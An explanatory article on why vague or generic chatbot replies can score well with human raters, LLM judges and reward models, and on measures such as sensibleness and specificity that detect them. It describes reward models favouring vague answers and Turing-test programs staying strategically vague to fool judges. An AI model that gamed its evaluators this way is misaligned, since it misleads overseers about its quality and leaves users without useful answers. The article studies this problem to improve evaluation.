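# Vagueness Mistaken for Quality in Chatbot Comparisons, and How to Detect It

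## What a vague reply is and how it can win a comparison

Researchers and developers compare chatbots by having a person or another language model score each reply or pick the better of two. The totals determine which system ranks higher, and developers also train new systems on these judgements. A known weakness of this method is that judges often approve replies that contain very little. A reply may pass because it would suit almost any message, or because it makes so few definite claims that nobody can catch a mistake in it. A chatbot that answers this way can rank above one that tells the user more.

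Suppose a user writes, "My sourdough comes out dense in the middle. What should I change?" One chatbot answers, "Great question! It's always worth looking into these things." Another answers, "Bread texture depends on many factors, including ingredients, fermentation and baking conditions. Small adjustments can make a real difference." A third answers, "The dough probably needs a longer rise. Leave it until it has grown by about half, then bake until the centre reaches 96 °C."

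The remark about a great question is a generic reply, meaning one that would be acceptable in many different contexts. (The context is everything said in the conversation before the reply being judged; in a single exchange, it is the user's prompt.) The same remark would fit just as well under a message about tax or knee pain. The remark about many factors is a low-information reply, which stays on the topic of the prompt but makes few definite, checkable claims. The term "vague" covers both kinds. Only the advice about rising time and temperature gives the baker something to try and could turn out to be wrong.

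The research has a stock example of each kind. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced Google's chatbot Meena, gives the example of answering "I love tennis" with "That's nice". The answer makes sense, but it would also make sense in dozens of other conversations, unlike "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!" *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates low information with two answers to a question about the health benefits of regular exercise. The specific answer is that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague answer is that exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health and enhances well-being. The vague answer lists four benefits and arguably looks fuller, so a low-information reply need not be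 short or look thin.

The difference matters because a test for one kind can miss the other. One test is to place a remark under an unrelated message and see whether it still fits. "Great question!" fits under a message about knee pain, so the test catches it. The remark about bread texture would look absurd there, so the test would pass it as specific to its own prompt. Counting checkable claims would catch the bread remark, but it would also penalize the line about Roger Federer, which contains hardly any claims and is a good thing to say to a tennis fan.

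Evaluators use several words for what a reply gets right, and they use them loosely. Finch and Choi (2020), in *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, went through 20 papers on chatbots and found 21 differently worded qualities that human judges had to rate, 11 of which appeared in a single paper. Many overlapped. Three of the qualities need separate names here:

- Sensibleness is whether a reply makes sense in its context. Some studies call it appropriateness.
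- Relevance is whether a reply is about what its context is about.
- Specificity is how closely a reply fits its own context, as opposed to suiting many.

Finch and Choi group sensibleness with relevance, but a reply can have one without the other. In a conversation about bread, "Sorry, I have to go now" makes sense, as it would almost anywhere, but is off topic, while "Bake it in the freezer" is on topic but makes no sense. Finch and Choi's definition of informativeness also combines two qualities that a vague reply can have separately, since it asks for information that is both non-generic and specific to the dialogue. A low informativeness score therefore doesn't show which fault the judge saw.

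| Reply to the baker | Makes sense? | About dense bread? | Fits this message only? | Claims that could prove wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Great question!…" | Yes | Barely | No | None |
| "Bread texture depends on…" | Yes | Yes | No, but it fits only questions about baking | Almost none |
| "The dough probably needs…" | Yes, if the advice is sound | Yes | Mostly | Several |

### Saying enough and staying on topic

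The philosopher Paul Grice described this distinction in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He observed that talk is usually a cooperative effort, and he set out maxims that cooperating speakers can expect one another to follow. The maxim of Quantity is to be as informative as the purpose of the exchange requires and no more, though Grice thought the second half was open to dispute. The maxim of Relation is to be relevant. The maxim of Quality is to avoid saying what you believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for, and the maxim of Manner is to be clear, brief and orderly.

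One of Grice's examples is a low-information reply. A and B are planning a holiday in France, and both know that A would like to visit a friend, C, if the detour is not too long. A asks where C lives, and B answers, "Somewhere in the South of France." The answer is relevant, so it satisfies the maxim of Relation, but it is too vague to plan a route with, so it fails Quantity. Khayrallah and Sedoc (2020), in *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity*, apply the maxims to a chatbot that has to say what colour grass is. "I don't know" breaks Quantity. "I like pizza" breaks Relation, and so would a long, accurate account of pizza dough. A judge who checks only for relevance will therefore accept B's answer, and one who checks only for information may accept the account of pizza dough.

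How much information a reply needs depends on what the conversation is for. If A had only wanted to know whether C gets much sun, "somewhere in the South of France" would have been enough. So you can't find vague replies by searching for vague phrases, because a phrase that is empty in one context can be sufficient in another.

Grice also explained B's poor answer by noting that B does not know the town, so a more informative answer would have meant saying something without adequate evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) describes this as a common dilemma in which the speaker must say either less than the listener wants or more than the evidence supports. A speaker in that position is right to be vague. Khayrallah and Sedoc allow for this by treating "I don't know" as a fault when the system could have given a better answer.

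### How evaluators collect judgements

*Open-Domain Conversational Agents* (2020) describes the two most common ways of having people evaluate a chatbot at the time. People either chose the better of two replies to the same context, or held a whole conversation with the chatbot and rated it on a numbered scale. Each format combines choices that the designer of an evaluation can make separately, and each choice affects how easily a vague reply passes for a good one.

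Judges can rate one system at a time on a scale, usually from 1 to 5, or compare two systems directly. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) reviews the drawbacks of scales. People are less reliable at giving absolute ratings than at telling two things apart, their standards drift over time, and the first system they see affects how they judge the next. A pairwise preference, which is a judge's choice of the better of two replies to the same context, avoids the scale. It also puts a specific reply next to a vague one, such as the remark about bread texture, so the judge can see what the vague one left out. The result still depends on the question judges are asked, since a bland reply could easily sound human but lose on interest. Smith and colleagues asked some workers which reply they would prefer in a long conversation, others which sounded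 more human, and others which was more interesting.

An evaluator computes a win rate from many pairwise preferences. It is the share of comparisons that a system wins. Against a single opponent, 50% means the two systems won equally often. The win rate does not show why the judge preferred one reply to another. It also depends on the opponent, so a chatbot can have a high win rate because the other system was poor.

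Evaluators must also decide where the contexts come from. Giving every system the same fixed prompts makes the comparison clean, but the result depends on how the prompts were chosen. Adiwardana and colleagues compiled 1,477 such contexts, each one to three turns long. They also ran live chats, in which a worker talked with the bot for at least 14 turns, starting from "Hi!" and with no set topic. Skantze and Doğruöz (2023), in *The Open-domain Paradox for Chatbots*, argue that people told to chat about anything mostly make small talk, because neither side knows what the conversation is for. "That's nice" is a normal contribution to small talk, so generic replies may do fairly well in open-ended chats, even though these seem like the more demanding test.

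Live comparisons now usually start from something the user wants. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains that a user of the public site types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. Arena's *FAQ* adds that only votes cast before the site reveals the models' names count towards its official rankings. A user who really has a dense loaf is well placed to notice an unhelpful reply, though someone only trying out the site may not care.

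The last choice is whether to judge single replies or whole conversations. "Interesting, tell me more!" is harmless once but becomes tiresome with repetition, and Smith and colleagues point out that a test of single replies to fixed contexts cannot detect this repetition. Judging the whole conversation can detect it, but does not show which replies were empty, and judges tend to give extra weight to what they read first and last. Researchers still treat the two as different things to measure. *TurnWise* (2026) compares a model's replies in multi-turn conversations with the same model's replies to equivalent single prompts. A win rate below 50% means the model does worse in conversation than its general ability would suggest.

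The judge in *TurnWise* is an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score replies or choose between them. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) describes both methods. In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives the user's instruction and two replies, then picks one. Evaluators use LLM judges because they are much cheaper than human judges.

A reward model does a related job, mostly during training. It is a model trained on preference data to give a reply a numerical score. As the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes the usual recipe, the data consist of pairs in which people chose one reply and rejected the other, and training pushes the score of the chosen reply above the score of the rejected one. The link between scores and choices is a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the scores of two replies to the same context, then

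P(reply 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The formula doesn't include the reason for a choice, so any feature that tends to accompany the chosen replies can raise a reply's score, whether or not people liked that feature. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) classes LLM judges as a generative kind of reward model and calls the reward signal at best a proxy for the real objective. A judge that favours vague replies produces a misleading ranking, while a reward model that favours them trains the next chatbot to be vague. Bharadwaj and colleagues found reward models that favoured vague answers more than people do.

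### Why the reply with the least in it can score highest

A judge who is asked only whether a reply is acceptable will accept the remark about bread texture. The judge will also accept the advice about rising time if it is right, but cannot give it extra credit for being useful. The advice, however, contains several details that could be wrong. Adiwardana and colleagues instructed their workers to label a reply as not making sense if it seemed illogical, out of context or factually wrong, so one false detail could cause an otherwise helpful answer to be rejected.

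If each definite claim in a reply has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, and the judge rejects any reply that contains an error, then a reply with five claims passes about 77% of the time (0.95⁵) and a reply with ten claims about 60%. A reply with no claims always passes. If two chatbots answer the same hundred questions, one making five claims per reply and the other making none, the judge will accept about 23 more replies from the second, even though the first has given about 77 users a correct and usable answer.

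Adiwardana and colleagues likewise argue that a model built only to make sense could settle on vague and boring replies, since these are a safe way to avoid a penalty. They wrote a trivial program called GenericBot to illustrate this. They also cite older cases, such as customer-service bots that answer any unfamiliar question with a stock apology, and entrants in Turing test contests that stayed strategically vague to avoid detection. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the people whose choices became training data may have penalised low-information replies less because broad statements are harder to falsify. A judge who checks only whether a reply is acceptable enforces Grice's maxim of Quality, and perhaps Relation, but not Quantity.

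The argument is weaker, though not refuted, when a judge has to choose the better of two replies, because the judge can then give credit for content. Suppose the judge adds *b* points for each correct claim and subtracts *c* points for each error, and a claim has probability *p* of being right. Adding a claim then changes the expected score by *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*. For the acceptability judge, *b* is zero, so adding a claim never raises the expected score. But if *b* is above zero and *p* is 95%, the penalty for an error would have to be more than nineteen times the credit for a correct claim before leaving the claim out gave a higher expected score. On easy questions, then, a judge who values content even slightly should prefer the specific chatbot.

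A vague reply is more likely to win on hard questions, where a specific claim may be as likely to be wrong as right. Such a claim helps a reply only if the judge penalises an error less than they reward a correct claim, and many judges would penalise the error more. A vague reply can also win on easy questions if the judge counts broad statements as content, giving "supports health" and "enhances well-being" each almost as much credit as a real finding about visceral fat. All of this assumes that the judge notices errors. A judge who cannot check the baking temperature has no reason to mark it down, so the risk is instead that they will favour confident, made-up detail.

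## Why human raters approve vague replies, and when they do not

People fill in meaning that a reply leaves out, a habit psychologists were studying long before anyone compared chatbots. Readers seldom add points for correct claims and subtract them for errors.

### Readers supply the meaning themselves

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) gave the 39 students in his introductory psychology class a questionnaire he had devised about hobbies, reading and ambitions. A week later, each student received a typed personality sketch with their own name on it. The sketches were all identical, with 13 statements such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself," most of which Forer had taken from a newsstand astrology book. Before they could compare notes, the students rated from 0 to 5 how well the questionnaire revealed personality and how well the sketch captured their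 own basic characteristics. They then marked each statement true, false or uncertain.

Sixteen students gave the sketch a 5, eighteen gave it a 4, and only five went lower. On average they accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements. Only two students accepted all 13, so at least fourteen of the sixteen who gave full marks had rejected or doubted at least one statement. Ratings of the questionnaire were even less closely related to the number of statements a student accepted, and the relation was not significant. One student accepted just five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the questionnaire a 4. Forer concluded that overall ratings mislead more than judgements of one statement at a time. People who chat with a bot and then give it a single mark are making an overall judgement.

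Forer explained that vague personality statements are true of nearly everyone, just as nearly everyone has two eyes, so a student's agreement with them is not evidence that the test can tell people apart. Likewise, an evaluator learns almost nothing about a chatbot when a rater agrees that its reply "That's nice" makes sense.

Psychologists use the term "Barnum effect" for people's tendency to accept general personality sketches as accurate descriptions of themselves. In *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, Dickson and Kelly (1985) reviewed the research and objected to the idea that these people are simply gullible. People accept many of the statements because they do fit, and because there is nothing else to compare them with. In a 1972 experiment by Snyder and Larson, people rated a general sketch as more accurate when told it was written specifically for them than when told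 it was true of people in general. Several later experiments found the same effect, although a few found no significant difference. Most studies also found that people accept flattering sketches more readily than unflattering ones. Chatbot replies are also addressed to the user personally, and phrases like "Great question!" add some flattery.

Dickson and Kelly also point out that clients may praise a clinician more for vague interpretations than for accurate, specific ones, which encourages the clinician to produce more vague ones. Training a chatbot on people's approval could similarly encourage vague replies. But the comparison is limited because a personality sketch is about the reader, and someone with a dense loaf has less reason to see themselves in a remark about bread texture. The Barnum effect probably matters most when people ask a chatbot about their own lives.

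The early chatbot ELIZA showed how little a program needs to contribute to such a conversation. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program that looked for keywords in the user's sentence and used rules attached to them to turn the sentence into a reply. In its best-known form, it imitated a psychotherapist who reflects the patient's statements back. Humphrys, a programmer who later wrote an abusive version of ELIZA, says that the patient does all the work. *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (Hutchens, 1996) reproduces a conversation in which a young woman types that her boyfriend made her come here, and ELIZA replies, "Your boyfriend made you come here." When she writes that she needs help, ELIZA returns a question about what it would mean to her if she got some. According to Hutchens, Weizenbaum's secretary demanded to be left alone with the program, and some practising psychiatrists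 believed it could grow into an almost fully automatic therapy. The tendency to credit a program with understanding because of replies like these became known as the ELIZA effect.

Some of ELIZA's lines were generic, such as its request for a specific example, which could follow almost any complaint. Its line about the boyfriend looks specific because it would make no sense in most other conversations, but it is still a low-information reply, since all of its detail came from the user.

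### Errors are easier to see than omissions

Readers can often find an error from the reply alone, but to find an omission they have to think of something the reply could have included. Forer's students could mark any statement false, but they had no genuine personality description to compare with the sketch. They saw the problem only when Forer read out the first statement and asked who had something similar, and every student raised a hand.

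Rating forms can make the imbalance worse. *What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019) asked people who had just chatted with a bot how often it had said something that did not make sense, how natural its English was, how much it had repeated itself and whether it had seemed to pay attention. It did not ask whether the bot's replies would have suited any other conversation equally well, so a rater who noticed this had nowhere to record it.

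An empty reply can still be conspicuous if, like "I don't know," it openly admits that the answer is missing. Hutchens reports an observation by Thomas Whalen, who entered programs in contests where judges tried to tell computers from people. The judges had little patience with "I don't know" and were more comfortable with an irrelevant reply, so an evasive program did better with an irrelevant reply than with an admission that it had no answer.

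### Vagueness as a contest strategy

These contests were versions of the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and decides whether the other party is a human or a machine. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the first Loebner Prize, held in Boston in 1991, where Shieber was a referee. Ten judges conversed with six programs and two people for about seven minutes each. Every conversation had a fixed topic, and the rules forbade judges to use "trickery or guile".

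The programmer Joseph Weintraub chose "whimsical conversation" as his program's topic. Shieber points out that whimsy is a style of talking rather than a topic, and that it protected the program from any failure, because judges could take replies that ignored the question or made no sense as whimsy, and replies that happened to fit as wit. Five of the ten judges classed the program as human, and it won the prize. Shieber named the strategy "PARRY's finesse" after PARRY, an earlier program that simulated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read transcripts could not tell PARRY from real patients, which commentators attributed to real patients also ignoring questions and changing the subject.

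Three judges decided that Cynthia Clay, a human participant who talked about Shakespeare, was a computer. At least one reasoned that no human would know that much about him. The judges had to decide who seemed human, so they had no reason to reward her for being informative. The numbers are small, and Shieber thinks the scoring may have inflated them slightly. The judges knew that at least two participants were people, and equipment failures had left exactly two people, so a judge who mistook a person for a computer also had to mistake a computer for a person.

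Programmers gave later entrants other excuses for saying little. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) describes two of these chatbots. A.L.I.C.E. won the Loebner Prize three times by choosing from a very long list of canned answers, and Eugene Goostman convinced 33% of the judges in another contest that it was human. Goostman's programmers presented it as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy with poor English, which gave judges an explanation for its odd or uninformative answers. In an exchange printed by Discover magazine, a judge greeted it with "how's tricks?" and it replied that it hadn't understood the question.

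These tactics depended partly on judges who could not press for an answer. In 1995 the Loebner organisers lifted the restriction on topics and allowed trick questions, and Hutchens reports that the programs did considerably worse. Weintraub's program still beat the others. Today's language models can discuss most subjects at length and need these tactics much less, but the contests are still a clear example of people accepting empty replies because the task gave them little reason to object.

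### An experiment that varied the replies

See and colleagues at Stanford and Facebook tested the connection between vagueness and ratings more directly. The chatbots of 2019 often gave replies like "That sounds like a lot of fun!", so the researchers built versions of one chatbot that differed in how much they repeated themselves, how specific their wording was, how closely they followed the user's last message and how many questions they asked. They tested 28 configurations, each with more than 100 crowdworkers. A worker and one version of the chatbot talked for six turns, playing assigned characters who were getting to know each other. The worker then answered eight questions about the chatbot, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers adjusted the results for workers who were generally harsh or lenient.

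To keep replies closer to the user's last message, they changed how the chatbot chose its words. A language model normally assigns each possible next word a probability, and the researchers added a bonus for words related in meaning to the message:

score(word) = log P(word | conversation so far) + *k* × similarity(word, last message).

A larger weight *k* pushed the chatbot harder to stay on the subject. When a user asked whether it often went for coffee, it answered "I do, when I am not playing the piano" at a weight of 0 and "I do, usually at starbucks" at 5. At 11, it listed drinks.

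See and colleagues read 100 examples and judged that the chatbot ignored the user less often when the bonus for staying close to the user's message had a weight of 5 than when it had a weight of 0. But crowdworkers gave the version with the bonus a listening score of 3.13, against 3.21 for the version without it, and a score for making sense of 3.41, against 3.70. Each score has an uncertainty of about 0.1, so the difference in listening may be chance, but the difference in making sense is less likely to be. The researchers suspected that, compared with themselves, the crowdworkers were less tolerant of slightly nonsensical replies and more tolerant of generic replies that had little to do with the user's message.

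The researchers did not test this guess. The bonus made some sentences stranger as well as more relevant, so a worker who marked down a strange sentence did not necessarily prefer bland ones. The workers could also tell when a chatbot went off topic. When the researchers reversed the bonus to push replies away from the user's message, the listening score dropped to 2.73. Current models can stay on topic without garbling their sentences, so a specific reply is now more likely to be false than nonsensical.

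The versions that differed in specificity are more informative. See and colleagues used the rarity of a reply's words as a rough measure of its specificity, and varied it in two ways. In some versions, they pushed the chatbot towards common or rare words as it wrote. In others, they trained it on replies sorted into ten levels of rarity, so that it learned to write naturally at whichever level they chose. The table gives the adjusted scores.

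| Version of the chatbot | Enjoyable | Interesting | Listening | Making sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong push towards common words (−10) | 2.41 | 2.35 | 2.89 | 3.28 |
| Mild push towards common words (−4) | 2.76 | 2.62 | 3.14 | 3.52 |
| No push | 2.82 | 2.84 | 3.10 | 3.58 |
| Mild push towards rare words (4) | 2.96 | 2.94 | 3.20 | 3.54 |
| Stronger push (6) | 2.91 | 2.93 | 3.09 | 3.41 |
| Strongest push (8) | 2.39 | 2.49 | 2.47 | 2.87 |
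| Trained to the most generic level (0) | 2.93 | 2.84 | 3.12 | 3.61 |
| Trained to a specific level (7) | 2.91 | 2.81 | 3.15 | 3.55 |

Of the versions that the researchers pushed towards generic or specific wording, people most enjoyed the one in the middle, with a weight of 4. It was about as specific as the people whose conversations it was trained on. Both extremes did badly, largely because they produced broken sentences, so the low score for the most generic version does not show that people dislike generic replies. The mild push towards common words is a fairer test. It lowered the chatbot's score for interest by 0.22 points but hardly changed its scores for listening or making sense.

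The two trained versions are the best evidence that raters approve vague replies. Both wrote mostly well-formed sentences, and one used much more generic wording than the other, but their scores differ by at most 0.06 on each of these four questions. Workers who rated one chatbot at a time did not mark the generic version down, even when asked how much they had enjoyed the conversation or how interesting it was.

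Workers were just as lenient about constant questions, a habit that had worked well for ELIZA. One version asked a question in 99.5% of its replies, yet only 11.9% of workers said it had asked about them too much. They did enjoy it less, rating it 2.74 for enjoyment, compared with 2.99 for a version that asked questions in about two-thirds of its replies. The workers may have felt that something was wrong without identifying it, although people playing a getting-to-know-you game probably expect a lot of questions.

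### Side by side, people chose the more specific chatbot

See and colleagues were surprised that greater specificity had so little effect on the scores for interest, so they ran a second test with some of the same conversations. Crowdworkers read two conversations side by side, one with a more specific version of the chatbot and one with a version that was not pushed to be more specific, and chose the more interesting speaker. After excluding careless workers, the researchers had roughly 300 judgements for each comparison. The more specific version won 84.1% of the time with a weight of 6, 75.5% with a weight of 4, and 56.2% when trained to level 7. In all three comparisons, the workers' most common reason was that the winner gave more information.

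These results count against the idea that people have a general taste for vagueness. On the rating scale, the version with a weight of 6 had led on interest by only 0.09 points, within the margin of error. See and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. Interest is subjective, so one person's 3 may be another's 2, and workers may have been rating the chatting task, which had limited interest whatever the bot said. It may also have helped that the judges in the second test were reading at leisure and did not have to take part in the conversation.

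Presentation affects scores on a scale in other ways too. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) asked 77 crowdworkers to score chatbot replies for readability and coherence. Workers who saw a reference reply with a score of 100 gave scores closer to 100 than workers who saw none. This is a reason not to read much into small differences between scores from separate studies, though it doesn't show that scales favour vague replies.

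The wording of the question could also change the winner. The chatbot that won 84.1% of comparisons on interest had scored lower than its blander opponent for making sense (3.41 against 3.58) and for the quality of its English.

A preference for specific small talk may not extend to other kinds of conversation. These chatbots were playing characters, so they could invent a job or a favourite band without any risk of being wrong, unlike a chatbot that gives baking advice. Some evidence beyond small talk comes from Bharadwaj and colleagues, who found that people favour vague rewrites less than reward models do.

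### Whether people notice tailoring

Two recent studies suggest that people notice some kinds of tailoring in chatbot replies and miss others. Evaluators therefore may not be able to detect generic replies reliably by asking raters whether a reply was written specifically for them.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind experiment in which 992 people discussed relationship advice with a chatbot on five consecutive days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that had summaries of their earlier conversations, one that had a profile based on a long questionnaire, or one that had no personal information beyond that day's conversation. People noticed the personalisation, and the differences in their ratings were substantial. At the end, the group whose chatbot had summaries rated it 0.67 standard deviations more personalised than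 the third group rated theirs, and the group whose chatbot had a profile rated it 0.79 higher than the third group did.

The groups gave the chatbot similar ratings for how appropriate, competent and useful it was, and for how close they felt to it. After the first session, though, the two groups with personalised versions reported being less willing to take its advice. This may have had little to do with personal information, because the version with summaries had no earlier conversations to draw on yet. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that differences in the chatbots' instructions may be responsible.

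The third version could respond to everything the person wrote that day, so it was not a vague chatbot. The experiment therefore compared good general knowledge of the user with none, and did not test how people would rate advice that ignored their problem. Each person also saw only one version, so nobody could compare it with another. Akbulut and colleagues cite a more favourable result from a 2026 study by Kirk and colleagues, in which users preferred replies from models trained on data about their preferences to replies from models without personalisation.

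Hofer, Haag and colleagues (2026), in *Personality as Relational Infrastructure*, tested a subtler kind of tailoring, based on personality. Ninety people each described five moments from the previous week, including what they had been doing, their mood and the weather. For each moment, GPT-4o wrote up to eight short messages encouraging them to exercise. All eight set-ups gave it these details, and four also included the person's scores on a personality test. The participants then rated every message, including how personally relevant and how generic it seemed. Adding the personality scores made no detectable difference to how that person rated a message.

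People who received a larger share of personality-based messages did rate their messages as more personalised and less generic overall. This is only weak evidence that tailoring adds up over time, because the share ranged only from 40% to 57% and the researchers did not assign it at random. The people with larger shares may have been more generous raters. The result for individual messages is firmer. People probably notice when a chatbot brings up something they told it yesterday, but may not notice a change of tone, especially when every message already refers to their own situation.

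A rater's impression that a reply was written for them is poor evidence that it was. In Snyder and Larson's experiment, a label alone made a general sketch seem more accurate. But people can recognise a general description when asked whether it is specific to them. Dickson and Kelly describe a 1977 study in which Greene asked students whether a general sketch was accurate and whether it described them as unique individuals. The students said it was accurate but recognised that it would describe their classmates just as well. Harris and Greene later found that people rated general sketches as more accurate but less individual than genuine personality test results.

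Other researchers had asked people to rate how well a personality sketch described them and how well it described people in general, and found that they thought it truer of themselves. Dickson and Kelly suggest that people may separate accuracy from uniqueness only when a direct question makes clear that a description can have one without the other. Similarly, raters who approve "That's nice" as a sensible answer may know that it would suit almost any message, but an evaluator can't learn this by asking only whether the answer makes sense.

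## Asking raters about sense and specificity separately

Adiwardana and colleagues, the Google team behind Meena, had crowdworkers judge sense and specificity separately. A worker reads a short conversation and a reply, and first decides whether the reply makes sense there. If it doesn't, it also counts as not specific. If it does, the worker then decides whether it is specific to that conversation. In the tennis example, which comes from the instructions for this task, "That's nice" is sensible but not specific, while the line about Roger Federer is both.

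A chatbot's sensibleness score is the percentage of its replies that workers found sensible, and its specificity score is the percentage they found specific. The mean of the two is the sensibleness and specificity average, or SSA. The team asked about sense first because it is the more concrete quality. They asked only two questions because, in pilot studies, further questions added no information and more subjective ones lowered agreement between workers.

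### GenericBot against DialoGPT

To show what the second question adds, the team ran GenericBot on their 1,477 fixed contexts. GenericBot answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Workers judged 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, Microsoft's neural chatbot. Ranking by sense alone would therefore have put a program with only two replies above a working chatbot. But none of GenericBot's replies counted as specific, compared with 39% of DialoGPT's. When the two scores were averaged, DialoGPT scored higher, with 51% to GenericBot's 35%.

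Workers judged that 30% of GenericBot's replies did not make sense, though. Some contexts are questions such as "Do you like cats?", to which "I don't know" is an odd answer. A program that always gave a bland reply that made sense would score 100% for sensibleness and 0% for specificity, for an average of 50%. That is one point below DialoGPT and above the 44% that Cleverbot, another older chatbot, scored on fixed contexts.

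Under SSA, a reply in effect scores 0 if it makes no sense, ½ if it makes sense but is generic, and 1 if it makes sense and is specific. Suppose a chatbot can give either a bland reply that is sure to make sense or a specific one that makes sense with probability *p*. The bland reply scores ½ and the specific one scores *p* on average, so the specific reply is the better choice only if *p* is above ½. SSA is better than scoring sensibleness alone, but it still rewards bland replies on the hardest questions, especially because a factual error counts as not making sense.

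Google's next chatbot put even more weight on sense. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, describe how the system predicted ratings for several candidate replies and sent the one with the highest value of

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting).

A bland reply that is certain to make sense scores 3. A specific but uninteresting one scores 4*p*, where *p* is its chance of making sense, so it wins only if *p* is above 75%. The team found that these weights worked well on all their measures, but the example shows how easily a choice of weights can reward bland replies again.

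### Why both percentages should be reported

In live chats, Mitsuku, a chatbot that had won the Loebner Prize five times, scored 72% for sensibleness and 40% for specificity, while Cleverbot scored 68% and 45%. Both averaged 56%. The differences between their scores are small, since with 899 labelled replies, each of Mitsuku's percentages has a margin of error of at least three points. But the ranking still depends on how the two measures are weighted. If sensibleness counted three times as much as specificity, Mitsuku would lead by 64 to 62, while on specificity alone Cleverbot would lead by five points.

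Reporting both percentages also lets a reader work out how many replies made sense but were generic. Only replies that made sense could be rated specific, so this share is the first percentage minus the second. The last column below shows it for the systems that Adiwardana and colleagues tested.

| Source of the replies | Setting | Makes sense | Specific | Average | Makes sense but not specific |
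|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenericBot | Fixed contexts | 70% | 0% | 35% | 70% |
| DialoGPT | Fixed contexts | 62% | 39% | 51% | 23% |
| People | Fixed contexts | 94% | 69% | 82% | 25% |
| XiaoIce | Live chat | 45% | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| Mitsuku | Live chat | 72% | 40% | 56% | 32% |
| Cleverbot | Live chat | 68% | 45% | 56% | 23% |
| People | Live chat | 97% | 75% | 86% | 22% |

DialoGPT's specificity was only 39%, mainly because many of its replies made no sense. Only 23% of its replies were sensible but generic, about the same share as for people. Among replies that made sense, DialoGPT does look somewhat blander, with 37% generic compared with 27% for people. XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot, had the lowest specificity apart from GenericBot, but more than half of its replies didn't make sense. The Google team also tested a limited version of XiaoIce under conditions that probably lowered its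 scores.

The rows for people show that a target of 100% specificity would be higher than human performance. Between a quarter and a third of what people wrote was not specific. The team attributed this to a momentary lack of ideas, interest or knowledge, though a general reply is sometimes the right one. The paper's headline figure for human performance, 86%, comes from company volunteers who knew they were chatting with another person. The figure is 82% on fixed contexts, where crowdworkers wrote the replies, and this is the fairer comparison for a chatbot that answered the same contexts.

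The human rate also depends on the conversation. *Building a Role Specified Open-Domain Dialogue System Leveraging Large-Scale Language Models* (Bae, Kwak and colleagues, 2022), a Korean study, tested a chatbot that makes regular calls to older people who live alone. People playing the caller's part made sense 95% of the time and were specific 83% of the time. The chatbot scored 94% and 78%. Because the sensibleness scores are so close, almost all of the difference between the averages comes from specificity, and averaging shrinks the five-point specificity gap to about three points. The same is likely to happen with current models, which seldom produce nonsense.

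### How far raters agree

Raters find specificity harder to judge than sense. In the tests of Meena on fixed contexts, five workers labelled each reply, and they agreed 76% of the time about sense and 66% of the time about specificity. People answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time, so the team also reported Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

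Agreement between workers was 0.42 for sense and 0.30 for specificity, so they disagreed 42% and 30% less often than they would have by chance. This is fairly weak agreement about any single reply, although many of the errors cancel out in a percentage based on 1,477 replies. The figures are averages over different versions of Meena. Workers probably agreed more about GenericBot, whose two replies are easy to recognise as generic. They did agree more about XiaoIce, at 77% for sense and 81% for specificity.

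Bae and colleagues found a similar pattern, with 85% agreement about sense and 67% about specificity. They suggest that workers split when a reply isn't specific in itself but is closely related to what came before, or when it is specific but not closely related. In their examples, all five workers thought that each reply made sense. All five also called a suggestion to take a short nap specific, in a conversation about tiredness. After the user said that their health was fine, three of the five called "That's good. Did you eat well?" specific, and two said the same of "I'll call you later". A majority vote labels only the first of these two replies specific, although they differ by one vote.

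### What other wordings let through

Some evaluators ask about interest instead of specificity. *Dialog System Technology Challenge 7* (Yoshino, Hori and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition in which three judges rated each reply from 1 to 5 for relevance, which included being appropriate, and for interest, which included being informative. One baseline always answered "I don't know what you mean." It scored 2.60 for relevance, not far behind the best system (2.99), while replies written by people scored 3.61. For interest it scored 2.32, about the same as a baseline that picked replies at random, while the best system scored 2.87. It therefore trailed the best system by 0.55 points for interest, compared with 0.39 for relevance, a much less decisive result than GenericBot's 0% for specificity. A stock joke that would amuse people in almost any conversation could also score well for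 interest.

*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022) uses a more direct wording. People who had just chatted with a model marked any replies that were not specific to what they had said and "could have been used in many different situations". This gives raters something definite to imagine, and it should easily catch "That's nice". The researchers asked for the unspecific replies because they expected fewer of them, so marking them would take less work. But a reply counts as specific unless someone marks it, so a careless rater makes the chatbot look better. To limit this, users had to tick a box if they had nothing to mark.

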